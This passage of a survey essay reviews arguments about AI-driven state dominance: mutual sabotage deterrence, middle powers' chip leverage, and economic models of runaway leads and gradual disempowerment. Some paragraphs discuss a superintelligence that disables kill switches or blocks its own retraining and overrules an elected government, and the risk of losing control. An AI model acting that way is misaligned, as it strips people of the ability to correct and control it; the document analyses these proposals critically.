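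A delay can still prevent one state from dominating if its rival is close behind. Suppose the United States is three months ahead of China and Chinese sabotage delays it by six months. China is now three months ahead, and the United States has reason to sabotage China in return. Repeated sabotage could keep the two roughly level, and MIRI reports that this often happened in exercises, where both sides slowed down but neither stopped. Delaying its rivals would help Russia much less, because it has no leading project of its own and would only postpone its defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state in Russia's position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

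Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the American research organisation RAND, ask why the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they observe that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research. They add that if the state refused all inspection and dug in, its rivals would at least know its intentions.

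That answer works only while protection remains expensive and incomplete. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) show that the required conditions are narrow: AI projects would need enough security to keep out terrorists and criminals, but not enough to keep out foreign intelligence services. They say that training that uses many thousands of advanced chips makes this possible, but the conditions could change.

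### Would threats lead to war?

Rehman and colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, and they call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider the bid for superintelligence the real aggression and sabotage a form of self-defence. They accept that premature attacks are a danger, but blame the race to superintelligence, which would make states nervous even if no one had a policy of sabotage. Barnett and Scher give this some support by rating the risk of war as high both under mutual threats of sabotage and in an American race for dominance. But even if the danger exists without MAIM, it doesn't follow that MAIM reduces it. That depends on whether warnings and inspections come into use before the first crisis.

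Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict. Missile strikes on data centres could end that record. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks features that make nuclear deterrence work, including a clear line that everyone recognises. A missile hitting a data centre in Texas would also kill people and damage an economy that increasingly depends on AI, so the US government might not treat it as a limited act.

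Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. These estimates are his own judgements. Multiplying them gives about a 25% chance that all three steps happen, even though each seems more likely than not. Otherwise, China may fail to see the danger, may not dare to act, or may act and find that the United States carries on.

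Some critics would draw the line earlier, and others would replace the threats. MIRI suggests acting much earlier, on advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor, though this would also delay many benefits of advanced AI. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or restrict it. A state that could survive whatever its rivals built would have less reason to attack them first. But the strategy assumes that defences can keep up, which believers in a strategic monopoly deny.

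### Why a race might be self-defeating

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this, but they argue that these assumptions are reasons not to race to build it. A rival that understood the danger would have reason to attack the project, perhaps gambling that a limited strike would not lead to nuclear war. Losing control of a system that could defeat every army would also be extremely dangerous, and the sudden leap needed for such an advantage would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. If the project still succeeded, the few people directing the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over foreigners, so an American victory could end American democracy.

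Secrecy would not solve the first problem. If foreign spies could get into the project, they could steal the results and keep up. If they were kept out, rival governments might attack as their only way to avoid defeat. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid a high risk of war. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race. The project might remain hidden, but its size makes this unlikely. Finally, rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but this would require a race so close that nobody could slow down for safety without risking defeat.

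They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but would rather race than be left behind. In their numerical illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1 to each. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above about 11%, so inspections would not have to make cheating very unlikely.

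Small changes to the numbers can reverse this conclusion. If being left behind meant permanent subjugation, worth −50 instead of 0, each state would need to be about 86% sure of the other before holding back. If a lone winner expected to get 12, racing would be better whatever the other side did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give the lone winner a low payoff because they expect war, loss of control or tyranny to spoil the victory. A president who thought the engineers could control the system, and who trusted himself with the power, would disagree. RAND's model of the decision to accelerate also depends on what leaders believe, since it weighs the perceived benefits of moving first against the perceived risks.

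In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, a government could rationally choose to build something that might kill everyone. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. A government that put its own survival first would go ahead. Better verification could change that decision by lowering the 20% risk from holding back.

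Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. They argue that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a weapon from civilian technology and the economy does not depend on the weapon, since otherwise inspections reveal too many other secrets. They expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. MIRI's point about general capabilities makes this doubtful, because the next commercial model may also be the next step towards superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman also note that training spread over many sites, or much more efficient algorithms, would make control harder.

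### States without frontier AI

Mutual sabotage protects only states that can carry it out, and a treaty between the United States and China might protect no other country. Middle powers need other ways to influence the leading state. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Leicht thinks they risk becoming comfortable but powerless. Their people might live better than today, while the AI powers grow so much faster that they no longer need anything the middle powers make.

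A lag of a few months would matter little to a country that only wanted a good enough translation program. Leicht argues that in cyberwarfare or financial trading no fixed level of capability is good enough, because how capable an AI needs to be depends on the opponent's AI. In 2026 Anthropic initially gave access to its Mythos model only to organisations in the United States, and by late May a few American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable AI.

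Many governments would like to respond by building their own AI. Leicht thinks this could trap them. A government first requires its offices to buy a domestic model, then protects the model with barriers against foreign ones. Companies that have to use the weaker model fall behind their foreign competitors, so they need protection too. South Korea and Taiwan once sheltered their industries successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world and could rejoin it from a stronger position. A European country that sheltered itself from much faster AI-driven growth would fall further behind each year.

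Forethought also advises middle powers against developing their own frontier AI. It proposes a two-stage plan, intended mainly for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They would first keep as much economic and military leverage as possible during an intelligence explosion, then use that leverage to ensure superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China crush them. Forethought says success at either stage would be enough.

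The first stage depends on access to the best AI. Middle powers could offer sites, electricity and money for American data centres in return for guaranteed use of the models. Leicht recommends the same bargain and argues that the United States would find the deal hard to break because it would lose computing power it had already paid for. Forethought adds that middle powers could invest in AI companies, support American foreign policy, and build the factories and robots that advanced AI will need. Those with nuclear weapons should preserve their ability to retaliate.

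Forethought and Leicht disagree about what should back up the bargain. Leicht advises middle powers to move closer to American AI and accept considerable dependence. Forethought wants them to have a credible alternative, and sees China as the only one. If the United States refused them access, they would threaten to sell chips and chip-making machines to China instead.

### The leverage of chip-making states

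A few middle powers control products that AI developers cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips, South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan makes the chips themselves. Leicht thinks these countries can simply build on their strengths as long as these products remain central to AI. Germany, Italy and Japan might gain a similar position through their manufacturing skill, since even a very capable AI needs factories to produce its inventions. He does not expect any of these advantages to last, but they give countries time and money to find the next one.

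A Dutch or South Korean embargo would come too late if the United States already owned enough chips for an intelligence explosion. Pressure from a company's suppliers has the same limit. Threatening an embargo works best before then, while each side still expects to need the other for years.

The credibility of a threat to turn to China also varies greatly by country. Taiwan can hardly threaten to side with a government that claims its territory, and South Korea and Japan rely on American forces for their defence. The Netherlands has more freedom, but might have to face American pressure alone. The chip-making states would have more negotiating power if they acted together, since the United States could otherwise offer one of them better terms and isolate the rest. One reader of Forethought's plan asked whether they would remain a bloc.

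Even a successful bargain might not last, because the United States could break it once it had superintelligence and no longer needed the middle powers' chips. Forethought therefore suggests that middle powers eventually demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could destroy the data centres if the United States cut off their access. This would preserve their leverage after chip sales stopped mattering, but the United States would have to let foreigners have the means to destroy its most valuable infrastructure. The switches would also have to keep working after a superintelligence had every opportunity to find and disable them.

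### AI that refuses to overthrow other governments

The second stage of Forethought's plan would protect middle powers that had lost their leverage. The United States would build its superintelligence to refuse any order to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty, but could still use it to become far richer than everyone else. Forethought argues optimistically that the United States would give up little, since conquering its allies is not an important aim for it. In return, other states would trade with it and would not attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war. Delaney considers a similar rule as a way to reassure China, but he doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit.

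Inspectors could read the developer's written rules for the model and test whether it refused forbidden orders. They would also need to know that the military was using the same model and that it had no hidden instructions. Even then, the government could retrain the model the next day or build another without the rule. Delaney's version would therefore require the AI to block any attempt to create a successor that lacked the safeguard.

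At that point, inspectors would have to judge who would win a fight, which Forethought compares to predicting the victor of a civil war. They would have to show that the president, Congress, the army and every other AI system together could not overcome the model, and they could not establish that by testing the model alone.

A change of government makes the problem worse. Suppose one president accepts the rule and voters then elect another who promised to abolish it. If the new president can have the model retrained, the commitment lasted only four years. If the model can stop the retraining, an AI has overruled an elected government on war and peace, and nobody can correct a badly written rule. Forethought admits that a truly binding commitment would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI, and that this might seem insane to Americans.

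A weaker commitment could still be useful while outsiders had some way to enforce it. If retraining took months and foreign inspectors could see it begin, other governments would have time to withhold chips, use their kill switches or raise their nuclear readiness. The commitment would give them warning, but they would depend on their own leverage for protection. Forethought advises middle powers to start early, by asking to see the rules for AI used in the American government and arguing that military AI should obey international law. It expects any real handover of control to be gradual, with no clear moment at which humans could no longer reverse it.

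The wording would also determine how much sovereignty survived. An AI that refused to bomb Portugal might still help American officials threaten to cut off the software that ran Portuguese hospitals. Forethought suggests a stronger version in which the superintelligence also guarantees other countries equal access to frontier AI. This would protect their practical independence, but the United States would have to give up control over its most valuable export, and the AI would have to enforce those terms against the US government.

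## Economic models of a lead that grows or fades

A country might come to dominate the world without attacking or sabotaging anyone if its economy grew so much faster than the others that it eventually produced nearly everything. It would break no international rule, and its rivals would have no obvious excuse to stop it. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in an August 2025 Forethought paper on outgrowing the rest of the world. He calls the paper speculative and sets aside whether other countries would use force to avoid falling behind.

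### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. While two countries grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes stay the same, so if the American economy is eight times the size of the British one today, it will still be eight times the size in a century. Davidson thinks AGI could end this pattern once machines do physical as well as mental work. A country could then use its output to build more machines, and those machines would produce more output to build still more, so its growth rate would keep rising.

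He represents this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after time t, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment equals k times output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast.

Suppose each country's growth rate is k times its output, with k = 0.01, and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. The larger country at first grows by 2% per period and the smaller by 1%. By t = 40 their outputs are 10 and about 1.7, and the ratio has risen from 2 to 6. By t = 49 the outputs are 100 and about 2, and the ratio is 51. The smaller country has almost doubled its output, but its share of the total has fallen from a third to about 2%.

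At t = 50 the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so it can only describe the period before physical limits constrain growth. Davidson's argument does not depend on such extreme growth. Suppose the leader's economy is 50% larger than the follower's and both grow at 3% a year, which puts the follower about 14 years behind. If the follower is still 14 years behind when output doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

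Coefficient Giving, an American grant-making organisation, applies the same reasoning in a model of poor countries that adopt AI late. It compares them to Tour de France cyclists, who spread out on a descent because a fixed gap in time becomes a longer gap in distance as everyone speeds up. In the model's central scenario, late adoption leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would be with no lag. Each year cut from the lag is worth about $42.6 trillion in present value.

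If growth accelerates, copying the leader protects a follower's share only when the copying gets faster too. At 3% growth, a country ten years behind has about three-quarters of the leader's income. At 30% growth, the same ten-year lag would leave it with about 7%. To keep three-quarters, it would have to cut the lag to just over one year.

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, and Clancy and Besiroglu also describe widespread doubt among economists in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk. The first step of Davidson's argument requires growth to accelerate, because if every country kept growing at the same constant rate, a large economy would not grow relative to a small one.

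### Trade and the 50% threshold

The equation treats each country as a closed economy, but countries that trade grow together. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with each other, they would form a bloc with 75% and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest on its own. He doubts that the United States could bargain its way from 25% to 50%, because its alternative to a deal would be isolation and a shrinking share.

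A lead in AI might give one country most of the world's output. Davidson points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, a period that includes the industrial revolution. The United States now produces about a third as much as the rest of the world combined. If that ratio also rose eightfold, the American share would be about 73%. China produces about 20% of world output, or a quarter as much as everyone else, so the same increase would bring its share to two-thirds.

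The British case is a weak reason to expect either result. Britain started with almost none of the world's output and took four centuries to reach 8%. An economy that already produces a quarter of the total has much less room to multiply its share. Britain's growth shows that a technological lead can greatly change a country's relative size, but no country has used one to pass the threshold in Davidson's argument.

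A group of allies might pass half of world output more easily. Davidson puts the European Union at about 15% of world output, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. Together with the United States, they make up 50.5%. On these rounded figures, the bloc would lose its majority if Australia alone left. Even its smaller members would have a lot of negotiating power at first, but they would lose it as the bloc's share grew and the others stopped needing them.

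A country that produced most of the world's output would still not be self-sufficient. The United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could replace the company's chip-printing machines. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would be very damaging, but he thinks a fast-growing country could recover quickly. If output everywhere fell to a third of its previous level, a country with 60% of world output would keep that share and need about 1.6 doublings to recover. That would take 19 months if its output doubled every year, or 11 days if it doubled every week. He thinks the leader would more likely replace its foreign suppliers gradually, so that its output never fell.

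The reply works only if the break hurts everyone about equally. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while the rest of the world's fell from 40 to 20, the leader would no longer produce a majority of world output. An embargo by countries that make things the leader cannot replace could cause this kind of unequal loss.

### How quickly followers could copy

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection to his own argument. Followers can copy technologies that the leader had to invent. This is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century. In AI, OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, made it much easier for others to build similar models. Competitors can also train models on the outputs of any model they can buy access to, and take apart chips and robots to see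 how they work.

To stop this, a government would have to act against its own companies. If an American firm sells an advanced robot to a German one, both firms profit, but other Germans can then study the robot, which helps Germany catch up. The American firm has no reason to care about that. The US government would have to block many such sales, making Americans poorer in the short run in exchange for a larger share of world output later. Davidson thinks a democracy would struggle to justify this policy, especially against other democracies.

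He also expects much of the new machinery to be abroad from the start, as in the first section's example of German factories. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and the first robots would build the next generation in the same places.

Davidson describes two ways a leader might overcome these pressures. A small group that had seized control of the United States could order its AI systems to block any sale that helped foreigners. Or the United States and its allies could extend their existing limits on chip exports and try to outgrow authoritarian states together. Several governments would then stay independent of one another, while countries outside the bloc would fall behind. Davidson is unsure whether diffusion would keep such a bloc below 90% of world output.

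Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay on soft takeoff introduced in the first section, replied in an online discussion of the paper that diffusion would fall sharply in an intelligence explosion. If a country's research ran at 100 times its normal speed, foreign engineers who took apart its products would still be working at human speed. They might need months to copy something that was obsolete by the time they finished. Leaks would also stop, because no human employees would know the important secrets and no human spy could join an all-AI team.

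Davidson answered that copying should speed up as much as inventing if the copiers have good AI, since they start with more clues than an inventor. He also thought that technology spread less through spying than through sales and publications. Kokotajlo replied that a country six months behind would not have good enough AI. Davidson largely accepted this for a very fast explosion, in which he thought a six-month lead might amount to having 1,000 times as many researchers, all much smarter and thinking four times as fast.

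They still disagreed about what would happen once AI software stopped improving so quickly. Davidson thought followers would soon have equally good AI, while building factories and robots might take many more years, which would give the followers time to recover. Kokotajlo expected this construction to overlap with the period of fast software progress, so that the leader would already own more than half of the world's useful machinery by the time its rivals had comparable software. He thought even a country as small as Israel might be able to outgrow everyone else from a six-month lead, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But governments that understood what was happening would have strong reasons to do both.

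The number of AI sellers could matter as much as the length of the lead. If two American companies had equally good systems, each would want German customers, and those customers could use the systems to copy American inventions. A single company that developed both the AI and the new machines could refuse to sell anything that helped its competitors.

A foreign government could at least tax the factories on its territory. This did not reassure Kokotajlo, because Europeans once built factories, mines and railways in Africa and India, and the local people did not gain control of them. A government benefits from the machines on its territory only if it can make their owners obey its laws.

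### Who might be excluded next

Members of a winning bloc would have reason to worry that a smaller bloc would later form within it and outgrow the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the winners could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

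Davidson suggests that members might take the risk anyway, or use AI to make a binding promise not to split again. He finds two other replies more persuasive. A bloc of democracies might stay together because its members shared an ideology that no smaller group could use to justify leaving. In a single country, the government could stop a breakaway group. The second reply depends on the government remaining stronger than the companies and people who own most of the economy, and very uneven growth could change that.

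### Making a lead permanent

Without new resources, a leader would eventually run out of things to invent, and the countries behind it would catch up. The leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest might increase its output about a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials. A country that temporarily reached 90% of world output could claim 90% of the solar system and keep that share after losing its technological lead.

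It is less clear that space would help a country become dominant in the first place. If a country with 60% of world output could claim only 60% of the resources in space, its share would not change. Davidson thinks the first country to arrive might be able to take much more, but he does not try to settle the question. Other countries would also have to let it take those resources.

### Could one company do it?

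In an appendix, Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which would give it almost all of the world's mental labour. It would then have to acquire more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than everyone else combined before another company developed equally advanced AI.

The world has about $400 trillion of this capital. Suppose the company buys $1 trillion of it and has nine months before its monopoly ends. If its machines could double their number every month, it would have $512 trillion by then. But Davidson estimates that capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion. The company could start more slowly if each doubling made the next one faster. If the doubling time halved with every three doublings, an initial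 doubling time of about 2.4 months would be enough.

Davidson later added a correction that makes the scenario more plausible. He now thinks the nine months should begin after the burst of rapid improvement in AI software, when the company would have much better AI for designing machines. He still thought a company was unlikely to succeed. It would have less trouble with diffusion than a country, because it could decide centrally what to sell, but its government would have good reason to intervene once the company began building so much industry.

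Even complete economic dominance would not remove nuclear deterrence. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either country. When a critic raised this point, Davidson agreed that he had overlooked it in his paper, but replied that such a rich country would eventually develop technology that could defeat nuclear retaliation. That technology would have to meet the very high standard of reliability described in the previous section.

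### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

In Davidson's equation, a larger isolated economy always extends its lead, and he considers diffusion separately. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) puts both forces into one model, in which either can outweigh the other. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a regime in which economic feedback keeps widening a leader's gap over a follower, until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. The definition does not cover whether the leader could give the follower orders.

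A companion post, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, explains why catching up in AI research might not be enough. Britain's lead in machinery and America's lead in semiconductors both faded as others copied them, and DeepSeek's model seemed to continue the pattern in AI. But two countries can have equally capable models while one uses AI far more widely and earns far more from it.

Sytsma therefore tracks several gaps between a leading bloc and a following one. The technology gap measures differences in the productivity of each unit of labour, human or machine. The deployment gap measures differences in how much AI each bloc has put to work, and the hardware gap measures differences in the chips, data centres and energy available to run it. A capital gap covers other buildings and machines. Each gap is the difference between two logarithms, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means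 the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means 100 times as much.

The gaps affect one another. Better technology encourages a bloc to use more AI, and wider use produces experience and data that improve the technology. Both raise income, which pays for more hardware. But copying and market saturation narrow the gaps between the two blocs.

When hardware is plentiful, two equations determine whether the gaps grow after the leader's initial head start has ended:

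yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

The number λx describes how the technology gap changes by itself. If λx is negative, the gap tends to close, and a value of −0.14, for example, would halve it in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. The number λz does the same for the deployment gap, and Sytsma assumes it is always negative. β is the strength of learning from use, and ρ is how strongly better technology increases use.

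The gaps close only if λx + λz is below zero and λx × λz is greater than β × ρ. When λx is positive, λx × λz is negative and the second condition fails, so the gaps grow. They can also grow when λx is negative, if learning and deployment reinforce each other strongly enough, which Sytsma calls a development flywheel. In his example, λx and λz are both −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. The product is 0.04 for the forces pulling the blocs together and 0.81 for the feedback, so the leader pulls away even though its technology keeps spreading.

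With these values the logarithmic gaps would double about once a year, so the ratio between the blocs would be squared each year. A leader with 1.1 times the follower's income would have about 1.2 times as much after one year, 1.5 times after two and 2.1 times after three. But 0.9 is a very strong effect. A leader that used twice as much AI as its rival would gain about 87% on it in technology within a year from learning alone. Sytsma says there is no empirical precedent for estimating either β or ρ.

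A shortage of hardware changes the calculation, because a bloc cannot learn from AI that it lacks the chips to run. If capital adjusts quickly, the gaps can then keep growing when β × μ is greater than λx × (λh + μ). Here μ is the strength with which extra income increases hardware, and λh is the rate at which a hardware gap grows or shrinks by itself. In the flywheel example, μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The leader still pulls away, but the logarithmic gap now takes about four and a half years to double. Sytsma equates a μ of 0.1 with spending 10% of national output on AI infrastructure, as in a wartime mobilisation.

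In another of his examples, which he calls a stable gap, a shortage of hardware makes the lead fade instead of grow. With plentiful hardware, the feedback would be 0.08 against a stabilising force of 0.0225, and the leader would pull away. With scarce hardware, the feedback is 0.01 against a stabilising force of 0.015, and the gap closes, though the logarithmic gap would take about 30 years to halve. A follower in that position might never face a runaway leader, but a generation of its politicians would have to negotiate while their country was behind.

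### The simulated outcomes

Nobody knows the values of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He varied the leader's head start from 3 to 24 months and assumed either fast or slow investment in other capital. The blocs converged in about 20% of the runs. The leader had 100 times the follower's income by year 20 in between 39% and 62% of the runs, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

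With a hundredfold gap, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire output. The remaining runs also count as divergent, but in those the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. Many income gaps between countries today are much larger, and a follower could easily remain independent.

These percentages are shares of the values Sytsma chose to sample, not probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the draws were above zero. Those runs were bound to diverge, so at most three-eighths of all runs could converge. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion.

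The result depends heavily on this one range. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those, or about 78%, reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 82, or about 5%, of the other 1,500 or so. Across all runs, about 51% did. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but thought a positive λx had only a 10% chance would put the probability of a hundredfold gap at about 13%.

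Sytsma's upper limit of 0.50 comes from an estimate of how much automated research might speed up AI software. He assumes that software progress accelerates fourfold, that half of it matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying. If only a tenth survived, the limit would be about 0.21, and about 41% of the draws would be positive instead of 62.5%. The calculation also estimates how fast the technology gap would widen, whereas λx measures how much that speed increases with the size of the gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Evidence on how much AI has automated AI research, which a later section examines, therefore matters more than further runs of the model.

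Sytsma also tested whether a follower could stop a leader that already had five times its income. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and limits its access to advanced hardware. In "ecosystem containment", the follower persuades other countries not to adopt the leader's AI. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented by year 20.

| Policy and strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
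|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial rarely works against an intelligence explosion because even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06. In most of these runs λx stays positive, and the leader still pulls away, delayed by about a year. Starting strong denial earlier prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps in Sytsma's runs. Without an explosion, the same policy can weaken several links in the feedback at once and bring the blocs back towards equality, though the 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 runs.

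These results assume that the follower can carry out the policy. A country with a fifth of its rival's income would have to restrict that rival's chips, investment and research, possibly against the wishes of countries that wanted to trade with the leader. The model also leaves out new alliances and other political responses, which might make the restrictions easier to impose or provoke a war.

A more serious limitation is that the two blocs in Sytsma's model do not trade, so the follower never makes anything the leader needs. The model also treats hardware as a single quantity, so it cannot represent a country like the Netherlands, which controls one essential machine. Davidson thought a leader would have to make a large and deliberate effort to separate itself from the rest of the world, but Sytsma's model assumes that separation from the start. The model can therefore show how quickly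 a follower might fall behind, but not how much the follower could demand for its cooperation along the way.

Sytsma also assumes that AI systems remain under control and can replace human workers completely. In a variation where they replace workers only partly, a decisive advantage is still possible but may develop at a different speed. Neither version includes how income is divided within a bloc, so the citizens of a bloc with 100 times its rival's income could still have no bargaining power.

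## Economic theory of what people could still bargain with

A country that won this kind of economic race might still contain millions of people whose labor nobody needed. Whether they shared in the growth would depend on what they could still withhold once machines could do their work.

### What people can withhold today

Most people's negotiating power begins with their work. For more than a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). An employer whose workers strike today loses production until they return. After full automation, a strike would cost the employer only what it takes to run more machines.

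Governments need people to work because they tax what people earn and buy, and they rely on most taxpayers to pay without being forced. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) puts corporate taxes at only 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. If AI companies came to pay most taxes, a government would lose little revenue when its citizens became poorer or refused to pay.

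People also have power as customers, since consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. But most people spend what they earn, so that power would shrink along with their wages. Companies would then produce for whoever still had money. Drago and Laine imagine an economy in which AI companies, landlords, energy firms and governments trade mainly with one another, and production serves aims such as controlling territory or colonising Mars.

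A government's reliance on human soldiers and police also protects people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot do too much harm to the population its soldiers come from, because the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. Replacing them with machines that obeyed the government would remove both checks. Revolt is the last resort of people without other power, and AI surveillance could make it much harder by identifying organisers before a crowd forms.

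People do not need to be economically productive to vote, so a fully automated country could go on holding elections. But a defeated president leaves office partly because officials and soldiers would stop obeying if he stayed. If machines did their jobs, an election result would take effect only if the machines acted on it. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a less visible loss of power, in which elected politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

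### Losing influence without a seizure of power

Kulveit and colleagues call this combined loss "gradual disempowerment". They distinguish explicit influence, such as voting or boycotting a company, from the implicit influence people have because the economy, the state and culture cannot function without them. They think implicit influence matters more but is easy to overlook, because nobody has seen a society without it.

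In their account, the process starts when companies hand decisions to AI because it is faster, cheaper and easy to copy. The law also favours AI, since employers must pay human workers a minimum wage and social security contributions but owe nothing similar for an AI system. Young people who expect machines to take over a profession stop training for it, which makes human workers scarcer and less skilled and gives companies another reason to automate. As wages disappear, money moves from households to companies that depend on AI, which can spend it on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Meanwhile, governments automate their offices and armies to keep up with other governments. By the time most people want to reverse these changes, they have little leverage left.

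Unlike the takeovers discussed in earlier sections, this scenario involves no plan to seize power, and every AI system may do exactly what its user asks. Even if a developer solved the technical problem of making AI obedient, people would still lose their influence, because each company and government would have its own reasons to stop relying on them.

Culture could change in a similar way. Beliefs that destroy the communities holding them have usually died out with those communities. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems could keep spreading such beliefs even if no humans held them. People might also get their news, advice and friendship from AI, which would give whoever shaped those systems great influence over what people wanted and whether they organised to get it.

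Redistribution would keep people fed but might make them more dependent on the government. Unlike taxpayers, people who live on government payments don't provide money the government needs. Kulveit and colleagues say that using the state to repair the economy this way relies entirely on the state, just as it has less reason to listen to its citizens.

People's economic disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people would live comfortably, perhaps better than today, while their share of income and decisions approached zero. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to obtain necessities in a very rich economy because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

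*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is a serious weakness, because a slow process gives people time to notice it, and workers who lost their jobs while they could still vote might elect a government that stopped it. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat such efforts, since a company or country that held back would fall behind. Their argument is weaker if the leading countries can agree to hold back together, though Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

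### The intelligence curse

In "The Intelligence Curse", Drago and Laine focus on what powerful people and organisations stand to gain from everyone else. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of states that depend on oil or mineral revenue to neglect their citizens.

They expect the change to start in large offices. Suppose AI can do a junior analyst's work better than the analyst for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the company pays now. The company first hires fewer graduates, then dismisses its remaining junior staff, and later replaces their managers as the systems improve. Eventually only the top executives remain, and some boards may decide that AI can do the executives' jobs too. Regulation, unions and cautious managers could slow this down, but a company that refused to automate would face competitors with much lower costs.

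Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. Full automation would remove the first reason and weaken the second. A common reply is that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that a government with no use for educated workers would have little incentive to pay for schools, however much parents wanted them. Parents without wages could not pay instead.

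The same change could lock in today's distribution of wealth. Money alone is often not enough to succeed, because talented people are rare, hard to identify and sometimes unwilling to sell their services. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin two years before SpaceX existed and gave it more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX far outperformed it. With AI, any rich investor could rent thousands of copies of the best engineer available. A talented newcomer without money would have nothing to offer that these investors could not already buy. Drago and Laine therefore fear that people would lose their chance to move up in society as well as their jobs.

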